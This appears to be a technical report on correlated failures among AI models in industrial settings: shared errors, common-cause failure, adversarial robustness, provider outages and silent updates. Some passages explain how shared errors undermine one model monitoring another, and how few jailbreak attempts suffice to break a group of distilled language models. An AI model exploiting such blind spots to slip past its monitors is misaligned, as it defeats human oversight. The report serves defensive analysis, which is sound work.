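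In the larger collection, coming from the same company or having the same architecture each raised agreement by about seven percentage points. Accurate models also shared more of their mistakes than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. So a factory that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones gets fewer errors, but the new models may make a larger share of them on the same cases.

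Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the firm Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting providers or model families can overstate a system's diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

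Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one language model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers, the marking model gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A second model that reviews a maintenance assistant's reports could approve a wrong diagnosis for the same reason.

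More recent studies use forecasting questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. Unrelated forecasters' errors would also be somewhat correlated, because Spiro subtracts the same outcome from each forecast. For example, two people who independently answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors.

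Combining copies of a single model adds very little accuracy over using one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation ρ of about 0.68 between the errors of two copies. If every pair among N forecasters has correlation ρ, their average is worth as much as the average of N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent forecasters. For ten copies, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. Ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

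Models that different makers train separately can still fail on the same cases if they are trained on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model might fail on a case. One is chance during training, such as the random numbers training starts from. Another model trained on the same data with different random numbers may get the case right. The other reason is that the data contains nothing that would help, so every model trained on it is likely to fail.

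If a certain type of crack appears in one of every 1,000 photographs on average, a set of 1,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The chance falls to 5% for 3,000 photographs and below 1% for 5,000. If ten camera makers all buy the same 1,000 photographs, there is a 37% chance that none of them has an example of the crack. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no training method avoids this. Keeping the chance of joint failure on a given case below γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

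### How much agreement to expect

All these measurements compare observed agreement with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues. Raghavan also worked on the earlier hiring theorem, and Nikhil Garg on the earlier comparison of language models.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 cracked castings, 800 are easy to recognise and 200 are hard. Two cameras catch every easy one, and each independently misses half of the hard ones. Each camera therefore misses 100 castings, or 10% of the batch, and the two miss 50 of the same castings, a quarter of the hard ones. That is five times the roughly 10 joint misses we would predict by multiplying 10% by 10%, even though the cameras' errors are independent once we know which castings are hard.

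Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline and reanalysed data from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that falls in a blind spot shared by all the models looks hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models did not seem correlated. After they added models from other companies, which got some of the "hard" questions right, the same OpenAI models showed excess agreement. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement.

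The researchers could not determine whether the 72 models on one leaderboard were a monoculture. They concluded that some monoculture exists on the other leaderboard, which consists mostly of open models, because those models clustered more by maker and family than by strength in particular subjects.

Difficulty may not fully explain why separate products fail on the same cases. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its test missed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. Those questions may have been hard, but the models also tended to choose the same wrong answer, and sometimes all 37 did. A tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key could cause this even if the models shared no component.

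An operator loses the same 50 castings whichever baseline is right, but the baseline matters for deciding what to do about them. If the two cameras miss the same cracks because they share an encoder, a different encoder may help. If the cracks barely show in a photograph, no second camera will catch them, and the factory needs another kind of test.

### The case for sharing a model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. The most common objection to monoculture is that every firm will reject a person whom their shared algorithm rates poorly. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs limits the number of people hired. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

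They accept that this changes if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. An applicant then has a better chance when firms use different algorithms than when they all use the same one, though they point out that this assumes more jobs. Inspection normally uses a threshold rather than a quota of castings to reject, so adding a second camera with different errors can reduce the number of cracked castings that pass.

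Kim and colleagues show the effect of thresholds in a hiring simulation where each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranked list. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Part of this gap may reflect applicants who suited none of the jobs rather than errors by the models.

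Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared system can combine the strengths of several algorithms. In their simulation of 1,000 candidates, firms hired better people when each firm had its own noisy estimate of every candidate's quality than when they all shared a single estimate of the same accuracy. They did better still when they all used the average of the separate estimates, which was also a shared system but contained far more information. By the same reasoning, a camera that averages five different models could be better than five cameras with one model each.

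They doubt that this is always practical, because someone has to pay for the separate models. The simulated estimates also had independent errors, which they consider unrealistic. Averaging removes only the part of the error that the models don't share.

They worry more that a monoculture may explore too little. If everyone follows one algorithm that always picks what currently looks best, nobody collects the evidence that would show a mistake. In their simulations, groups that did not share information were collectively more likely to identify the better of two options. Similarly, plants that all follow one model might reject a new alloy after a few bad batches and never learn that it was sound.

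However, they note that faults may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes every decision. A shared encoder has this advantage if the products built on it can adopt the corrected version. But in the hiring model, no firm is responsible for catching another's mistakes. Factories often install a second system to do that, so errors shared by both systems do much more harm there.

### What shared errors do to a backup

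Suppose a factory uses two cameras and ships a casting only if both pass it. Let p be the chance that one camera misses a crack. If the cameras' errors are independent, both miss it with probability p². Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components that are meant to back each other up, and they often estimate its effect with a single number, β (beta). This is the share of one component's failures whose cause also affects the other. The chance that both fail is then about

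βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The term βp covers failures with a common cause, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both cameras miss a crack is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. This is about 11 times the probability for independent cameras, 0.0001, even though nine-tenths of each camera's errors are independent of the other's.

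| β | Cracks missed by both cameras, per million (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 1,081 |
| 0.5 | 5,025 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

Adding a third camera doesn't solve the problem if it shares the same common cause. All three would still miss about 1,000 cracks per million, whereas three independent cameras would all miss only one. If β stays at 0.1, halving each camera's miss rate only halves the number of joint misses, whereas with two independent cameras it would cut the number to a quarter.

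The common cause might be a hairline crack that both encoders embed as a scratch, a type of defect missing from both makers' training data, or an outage at a provider that both products depend on. The figures for language models can't be used directly as β in the formula. Kim and colleagues' 60% is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The factory needs to know how often the second camera misses a crack that the first has missed.

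Software engineers have tested the same assumption of independence by having several people write the same program. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that 27 independently written versions of a missile-launch program failed together far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to obtain 48 programs that passed an initial screening, then ran them all on the same million inputs.

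Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent. Pairs of programs from different agents or in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. In the most common error, many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through all three points is sometimes larger.

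Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from better programs outvoting that one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that votes among three or five programs achieved 43% or 44% of the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. If a single program is right 90% of the time, for example, a vote among three independent ones would be right 97.2% of the time, but a vote that achieved 43% of that gain would be right only 93.1% of the time. When one model had written all the programs, the share of the gain achieved was below 30%. The study covered 224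 problems, twelve models and five programming languages, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

These results are for programs, so they do not give a value of β for two cameras with the same encoder. A factory would have to measure it, which takes many defective parts. If p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, both cameras would be expected to miss about 11 of the same 10,000 cracked castings, compared with one if their errors were independent. The foundry with a dozen photographs of cracked castings could not detect this difference. It would be safer to assume that two cameras with one encoder share many of their errors.

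### Counting the attacks that break a group

The formula treats failures as random events, but an attacker can search for inputs that defeat both cameras. The usual robustness tests don't measure this risk well, because an attack success rate describes one model at a time and a transfer rate describes how far a single attack spreads. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) ask instead how many different attacks it takes to break most of the models in a group.

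Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) measures how many different attacks it takes to break a group of models, relative to the group's size. Each attack alters the same original input, such as a photograph of a cracked casting, within the perturbation budget. SAR is k/M, where M is the number of models and k is the smallest number of altered versions that together break at least a chosen fraction, 1 − δ, of the models. A low value means that a few attacks are enough because the models have weaknesses in common.

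Suppose there are six cameras and the attacker can produce three altered photographs:

| Altered photograph | Cameras that it fools |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

A and B together fool all six cameras, and no single photograph does, so SAR for the whole group is 2/6, or 0.33. If the attacker needs to fool only four of the six, C is enough, and SAR is 1/6, or 0.17. Finding the fewest photographs that fool the required number of cameras is a set-cover problem. It is easy with three photographs, but no known method solves large cases exactly in a reasonable time.

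Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy method. They look for one altered input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken enough of the group. For images they use PGD, and each step follows the average gradient of the models not yet broken. In the example, the greedy method would start with C because it fools the most cameras. It would then need A for camera 1 and B for camera 6, using three photographs where two suffice and estimating SAR at 0.5 instead of 0.33.

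The estimate can therefore be too high but never too low. Even if every attack were the best possible, the method could use up to 1 + ln(n) times as many attacks as necessary to break n models, or about 3.1 times as many for eight models. In practice, the search may also miss an altered input that would have broken several models at once, and that error has no general limit. A high estimate is therefore weak evidence of safety.

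SAR also needs to be read alongside the robustness of the individual models, because it is defined as 1 both when every model needs its own attack and when the attacks can't break enough of the group. In the first case, the models might be very easy to defeat one at a time. SAR gives every model equal weight, whether it runs in one camera or in ten thousand.

### What happens after training on a common teacher

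Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the measure on three groups of 20 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in the first group differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The third group clearly had the highest SAR at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and its SAR was still the highest at larger budgets.

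They then used distillation on the varied group. A single teacher network labelled 240,000 pictures of digits, and all 20 networks trained on its labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual networks hardly changed.

The researchers also tested groups of language models, which they trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. (Parts of the paper give the second teacher as Opus 4.5.) A model counted as broken if it gave a harmful answer to a request. The table shows the number of attacks needed to break every model in a group, averaged over 100 requests.

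| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

DeepSeek-R1's outputs had the larger effect on the eight models, and Claude's on the six, so neither teacher was consistently worse. The total fall for the six models was 47%. An attacker who had needed more than three attacks per request could now often succeed with one or two.

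The common teacher may not explain the whole decline. The experiment compared each group before and after training but had no comparison group in which every model learned from a different teacher. Han and Takahashi's tests of fine-tuned Llama models suggested that further training can weaken a model's safeguards by itself. Also, if the attacks never broke every model in a group, the request was counted as needing the maximum number of attacks, so the average falls when a model that used to resist stops doing so. In a separate group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while SAR fell by 15%, which suggests that the weaknesses became more alike as well as more numerous. The digit experiment gives clearer evidence of this because individual robustness held steady, but its networks are far simpler than any industrial model.

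A product can pass its own robustness test while this happens because the test measures how many weaknesses the product has, whereas SAR also depends on whether other products share them. For example, six cameras might each fail on two kinds of altered image, with no overlap between cameras, so an attacker needs six attacks to fool them all. Suppose the makers then train their cameras on labels from the same large model, and each camera now fails on only one kind, which is the same for all six. Every maker's test results improve, but one attack now fools all six cameras.

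No maker could discover these shared failures from its own product alone. Estimating SAR with the PGD method requires the weights of every model in the group, which competing firms are unlikely to give each other. An operator with two cameras from different makers can at least test whether images that fool one also fool the other, but anyone exposed to hundreds of products at once, such as an insurer, would need the makers' cooperation.

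## Outages, silent updates and withdrawn models

A product can also stop working or behave differently without an attack or a change to its own code. A maintenance assistant that sends questions to a provider's servers depends on everything those servers depend on, and the assistant's maker may not know what that includes.

### A fault two firms away

On 23 July 2026, one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers was doing routine network maintenance. According to OpenAI's incident report (OpenAI, 2026), the supplier's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to devices that carried traffic in and out of whole regions, and removed some of the routes. Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they rely on then failed or timed out.

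OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic out of the affected region after about an hour, and the services first recovered after three and a half hours. Then the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks blocked traffic in other regions, which caused a second wave of errors. The services fully recovered almost seven hours after the outage began. If a plant's assistant stopped working that morning, probably neither the plant nor the assistant's maker had a contract with the company that made the mistake.

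Other failures started inside OpenAI. OpenAI reports that on 14 July a change to its web routing sent too much traffic to too few servers, and some people couldn't load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. In another case, a configuration update was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use, which disrupted sign-in and conversations.

On 2 June, OpenAI wrongly rejected requests from Codex, its coding tool, with the error code 429. That code normally means a customer has sent too many requests. Software that receives it often waits and tries again, which helps little when the fault is the provider's and lasts two hours.

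### Three providers in one morning

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all failed within an hour and a half of one another. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that all three rarely go down at once.

The timeline below draws mainly on status notices collected in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026), and on a WIRED report that quotes the companies' status pages and an OpenAI statement. Cursor is a programming tool that runs on several providers' models.

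| Pacific Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Errors rise on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its phone apps and for other firms' software |
| 6:41 | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause of Claude's errors |
| 7:17 | Cursor warns its users of errors from Anthropic's models |
| 7:43 | A routing error starts to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
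| 8:25 | Only Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have raised error rates |
| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:31 | Cursor reports that service is back to normal |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:05 | xAI marks Grok's outage as resolved |

xAI attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". It didn't name the partners or say what had broken, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). OpenAI blamed its own failure on the routing error. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED, but a spokesperson called the problem an "infrastructure issue" without identifying an outside supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

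Many people inferred that the Memphis fault had also hit Claude. Anthropic had announced in May that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis that supplies more than 300 megawatts. The deal let Anthropic raise its usage limits and stop lowering them at peak hours for some subscribers. It relieved a shortage but made Claude partly dependent on a competitor's data centre.

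The timing fits, since Claude's errors began seven minutes before xAI's recorded start. IsDown also reports that Claude's users received error 529, which means the servers are overloaded, as one would expect if a provider suddenly had fewer machines for the same number of requests.

However, SpaceX has a second large data centre in the Memphis area, Colossus 2, and xAI didn't say which one had failed. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Elon Musk had said xAI moved its training to Colossus 2 before leasing out Colossus 1, but that doesn't establish which site runs Grok for its users. Anthropic also runs Claude on other companies' infrastructure. Less than a week earlier, it had publicly blamed a cloud supplier for a different fault, but it didn't blame a supplier this time. The Memphis outage remains the most likely explanation for Claude's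 errors, but neither company confirmed it in the days that followed.

The explanation for ChatGPT's failure is less certain. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that some users on X suggested people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's statement mentions no surge in traffic. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records that people who tried to open ChatGPT reported 404 errors. A server normally sends a 404 when it can't find the requested page, and a different code when it is overloaded.

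The routing change on 14 July caused an overload, so a surge of displaced users could still have contributed. Such a surge might also lead engineers or automatic systems to reroute traffic. But nobody has published evidence that displaced users caused the routing error.

A failure at a shared cloud company is another possibility. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that much of the coverage blamed a region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Microsoft's incident history had no matching entry. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

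The overlap alone can't show that all three companies shared a cause, because it could be a coincidence. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents on OpenAI's public list for July and 19 for August. If incidents happened at random at those rates, the chance of at least one OpenAI incident starting during the nearly three hours of Claude's errors would be 7% to 13%. Most listed incidents were presumably smaller than this one, so the chance of a coincidence on this scale is lower.

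### What happened to Cursor and to backup plans

Cursor's code editor, command-line tool, cloud agents and automations had errors for more than two hours. In its notices, Cursor attributed them to an "upstream Anthropic issue". International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor also blamed Grok's problems. A firm that used Cursor could therefore lose part of a tool it paid for because of a fault at a company it had never dealt with.

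Between 7:43 and 8:17, all three providers had confirmed problems at the same time, so customers with accounts at all three had no unaffected one to switch to. Some requests may still have succeeded, since Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates rather than complete shutdowns.

It is also unclear how far products built on OpenAI's models were affected. Product makers normally connect through OpenAI's API, the interface for other firms' software. OpenAI named only ChatGPT and Codex in its notice, but IsDown listed APIs among the affected components. If the API kept working properly, a product that could switch from Claude to an OpenAI model may have got through the morning without trouble.

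The cause of an outage matters to a factory choosing a backup. If Claude and Grok failed because of a problem at the same building, each is a poor backup for the other, even though different companies trained them. In the formula for common-cause failure, a shared building raises β without making the models' answers more alike.

### What user reports can show

Ookla, which owns Downdetector, a site where people report that a service isn't working, analysed American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). It counted a major disruption day whenever reports about a service exceeded ten times their normal daily volume. Across four AI services, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

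Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. These figures are good evidence that American users had many more bad days with Claude, but weak evidence that AI services in general had become much less reliable.

Growth in the number of users can raise the outage count even if a service fails no more often. Ookla takes the normal volume of reports to be the service's own median, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). If the median over the whole period is 100 reports a day, the threshold is 1,000. An outage that draws 400 reports in early 2025 doesn't count, but if the service then triples its users, the same outage a year later draws 1,200 and does. Claude's business was growing very quickly, with Morningstar putting Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $30 billion by the time of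 the SpaceX deal.

The totals also depend on who collects the reports. For the ChatGPT outage on 3 September, Notebookcheck gives a Downdetector peak of more than 35,000 reports in the US. Pulsetic, a smaller monitoring service, gives a peak of 11 reports an hour in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Downdetector also received about 500 reports about Gemini that day, although Google never confirmed an outage. Some of the people reporting may have had a real problem with Gemini, and others may have blamed the wrong service.

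User reports can signal an outage before providers' status pages do, as they did on 3 September. But they can't show how long a fault lasted, what caused it or whether a product built on the model failed too. A technician whose maintenance assistant stops answering will probably call the assistant's maker and may not know that it runs on Claude.

The providers' own availability figures are more useful for estimating downtime. In early September, according to Notebookcheck, OpenAI reported 99.94% availability for its APIs over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.5%. That is about 1.3 hours of downtime for OpenAI and 10.8 hours for Anthropic. Almost 11 hours in a quarter would be serious for a system that must approve every casting on a line running day and night, but tolerable for one that drafts weekly reports. Both figures are averages across models and types of customer, so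 a particular product may have done much better or worse.

### When the service stays up but the answers change

An outage is at least easy to notice. A provider can also alter a model's behaviour while every request still gets a reply.

Sometimes this is an accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults that had made Claude's answers worse. One fault sent short requests to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

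The misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests to Claude through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Two product makers could therefore have chosen the same model and written the same instructions, and only the one that bought directly from Anthropic would have had a noticeably worse product.

Small faults of this kind are hard to catch by testing. Suppose a provider sends 1% of requests at random to a badly configured server, and a product maker runs 50 test questions every morning. On about 61% of mornings (0.99⁵⁰), none of the questions would reach the bad server. Even when one does, the answer may still be right.

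Deliberate updates can also break products. In the best-known measurement, now an old one, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and reported the results in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Accuracy in telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of the model's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

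The second drop happened because the June version added formatting marks around its code, and the researchers' test ran the whole answer as a program. A person would have ignored the marks, but a product that passed the answer straight to another program would have stopped working. Those models are long out of date, so the figures don't show how much today's updates change. But any product that reads a model's answers automatically can still fail this way.

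A better model can also make a product worse. Suppose a maintenance assistant asks a model to rate each fault from 1 to 10 and calls a technician at 7 or above. The old version rates urgent faults 7 or 8 and minor ones anywhere up to 6. The new version separates the two groups more clearly but gives lower scores, rating urgent faults 6 and minor ones 4 or below, so the assistant never calls a technician. The assistant's maker could fix this by lowering the threshold to 5, but only after noticing that the scores had changed.

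### Why pinning a version only buys time

Providers commonly offer a model under a general name, which they periodically move to a newer version, and under dated names that each refer to one fixed version. Version pinning means requesting a model by its dated name. A product maker who had pinned the March version of GPT-4 would have kept getting code in the old format until they switched versions.

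Pinning normally fixes the model's weights, but the provider still controls the servers, the routing and the software that runs the model. Pinning would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, because the misrouted requests still went to the model the customer had asked for.

It can also prolong an outage. On 3 September, Anthropic's newest models had recovered by 8:25, but Claude Opus 4.8 had errors until 9:16. A product that accepted only Opus 4.8 had to wait almost an hour longer than one that could switch to a newer model, though the second product would have spent that time running on a model its maker might not have tested.

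Providers eventually retire old versions. In *GPT-4 API general availability and deprecation of older models in the Completions API* (2023), OpenAI announced that it would shut down its early embedding models in January 2024. Firms had used these models to search their documents, and switching to the replacement meant processing all their stored text again. OpenAI offered to pay for this, which helped with the computing bill, but firms still had to set new similarity thresholds for their searches.

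The long life of industrial equipment makes the mismatch worse. If a provider retired each version after 18 months, a machine with a ten-year service life would go through six forced changes. A maker who kept each version until it was retired would also face several accumulated changes at once, on a deadline set by the provider.

Downloading the weights is a more lasting form of pinning, since the provider can't alter or retire a copy on the product maker's own computer. The maker then has to deal with newly discovered defects and keep the model running on new hardware without relying on the provider.

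### Withdrawal by government order

A model may also become unavailable to some customers while still working for everyone else. The order to keep foreign nationals off Anthropic's top models was one example. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was another, and it has led to a longer legal fight.

The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This would have forced defence contractors to stop using Claude, even in work for civilian customers.

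A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the formal designation was much narrower. In his reading, contractors could not use Claude as a direct part of their work under Pentagon contracts but could keep it for everything else. On that reading, an aircraft-parts manufacturer would have to replace Claude in software that analyses test results for a military engine, but not in the assistant that answers its airline customers.

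Even the narrower version could take a lot of work. A contractor would have to check which of other firms' products use Claude, since its programmers may be using it through a tool such as Cursor. A company that sells one maintenance assistant to both a naval shipyard and a car plant would have to move both customers to another model or support two versions. Each replacement model would need its own instructions and thresholds, and the old test results would no longer apply.

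The courts have disagreed so far. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

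According to the law firm's account of the appeals ruling, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Any provider that runs a model on its own servers has some ability of this kind, because it can change the model or the way it serves it after a customer has finished testing. The government feared that Anthropic would use that ability on purpose, but most product makers are more likely to face a mistaken configuration change or a retirement date.

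## Which defences help, and who can apply them

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to resist altered inputs, but only the provider can do this for a closed model. A product maker without the weights can still process or screen each picture before sending it to the model. An operator may be able to do neither, but can limit a robot arm's speed or add an ultrasonic tester after the inspection camera.

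### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ until the average error on the training pictures is small. Adversarial training does the same for the error on the worst altered version of each picture:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is the right answer, f_θ is the model and L is its error. For each picture, PGD searches for the change δ within the budget that raises the error most. The training step then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered picture right. Because the worst δ depends on the weights, the search must be repeated at every training step. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Double Visual Defense* that repeating the search often adds five to ten times as much computing.

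Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. Suppose each of a hundred pixels is on average 0.02 brighter on cracked castings than on sound ones. Each pixel is weak evidence alone, but together they are good evidence, so a model trained in the ordinary way will use them all. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can reverse the difference in all of them. Adversarial training therefore teaches the model to ignore these pixels and rely on larger differences, which makes it harder to fool but removes evidence that helps it classify unaltered pictures.

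### Robust versions of CLIP

Because training from scratch is expensive, robust CLIP encoders usually start from the already trained model. One widely used method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy F₀ of the original encoder and trains a new encoder F to minimise |F₀(x) − F(x′)|², where x′ is the altered version of x that PGD finds. This requires no labels and keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, so a product maker can swap the encoder into an existing product with less refitting.

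In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added captions to this method. They also trained the encoder to place each altered picture closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong one. The training ran on two GPUs, which many firms and universities could afford. Across 11 collections of pictures, accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 0% to 38.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 76.4% to 57.4%. FARE did about as well, with 37.7% under attack and 58.3% on unaltered pictures.

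The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures varied greatly between collections. Accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 93.7% on a set of everyday objects and animals, but from 63.1% to 16.3% on satellite images, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The training pictures showed everyday scenes, which X-rays of castings resemble no more than satellite images do.

The encoder kept most of its robustness when the researchers put it into LLaVA without retraining anything else. With this encoder, LLaVA's average score on questions about pictures was 47.5% without an attack and 30.1% under attack, compared with 55.3% and 2.5% with the ordinary encoder. LLaVA therefore kept 63% of its normal score under attack, compared with 68% for the encoder alone. On captioning, it kept about half.

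Wang, Xie and colleagues paid for the expensive option and trained a CLIP-type encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start. Its final version took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The table compares it with OpenAI's CLIP and FARE. Each cell gives the score on unaltered pictures, then under attack at 4/255, in per cent. (For the last column, OpenAI's encoder was a lower-resolution version.)

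| Encoder | ImageNet | Car models | Satellite images | Questions about pictures, in LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6 / 0 | 79.4 / 0 | 61.4 / 0 | 71.5 / 0.3 |
| FARE | 70.8 / 35.4 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 66.4 / 30.5 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 91.7 / 88.0 | 37.8 / 5.0 | 74.8 / 59.6 |

These results are much better than those from fine-tuning. The researchers say that the encoder loses little or no ordinary accuracy, which is too generous. ΔCLIP has about twice as many weights as the CLIP model in the table and was trained on more images, so an ordinary encoder of the same size trained on the same images would probably have scored higher. Even ΔCLIP can fail almost completely on unusual images, as the satellite column shows.

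A robust encoder reduces the total number of errors only if attacks are common enough. On the 11 collections, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' encoder was 19.0 percentage points less accurate than CLIP on unaltered pictures and 38.9 points more accurate on attacked ones. If q is the share of pictures attacked, the robust encoder makes fewer errors overall only when 38.9q > 19.0(1 − q), which requires q to be above 33%. For ΔCLIP on ImageNet, the threshold is about 3%. Few factories would expect even 3% of their pictures to be attacked. However, the calculation counts every error equally, and an attacker would choose the castings whose failure does the most damage.

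Robust encoders don't clearly do better under ordinary disturbances either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit of vision-language models under natural variation, reports that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a robust DINOv2 made with FARE, and reports that robust encoders were better at judging how similar two unaltered pictures look, with gains of 3% to 7%. Those gains may not carry over to AnomalyDINO, which also works by comparing pictures, because the test measured agreement with human judgements of similarity, and a person could easily judge two castings alike when one has a hairline crack.

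### What further training does to robustness

LLaVA kept most of its encoder's robustness because nobody changed the encoder afterwards. Fine-tuning the encoder on ordinary pictures, as a product maker might, may make it rely on fragile features again. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that high robustness still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning, which can take ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Training against a single-gradient-step attack instead of PGD cut the training time to a quarter and lost only 0.39 points of robustness at a budget of 4/255, or 1.39 at 8/255.

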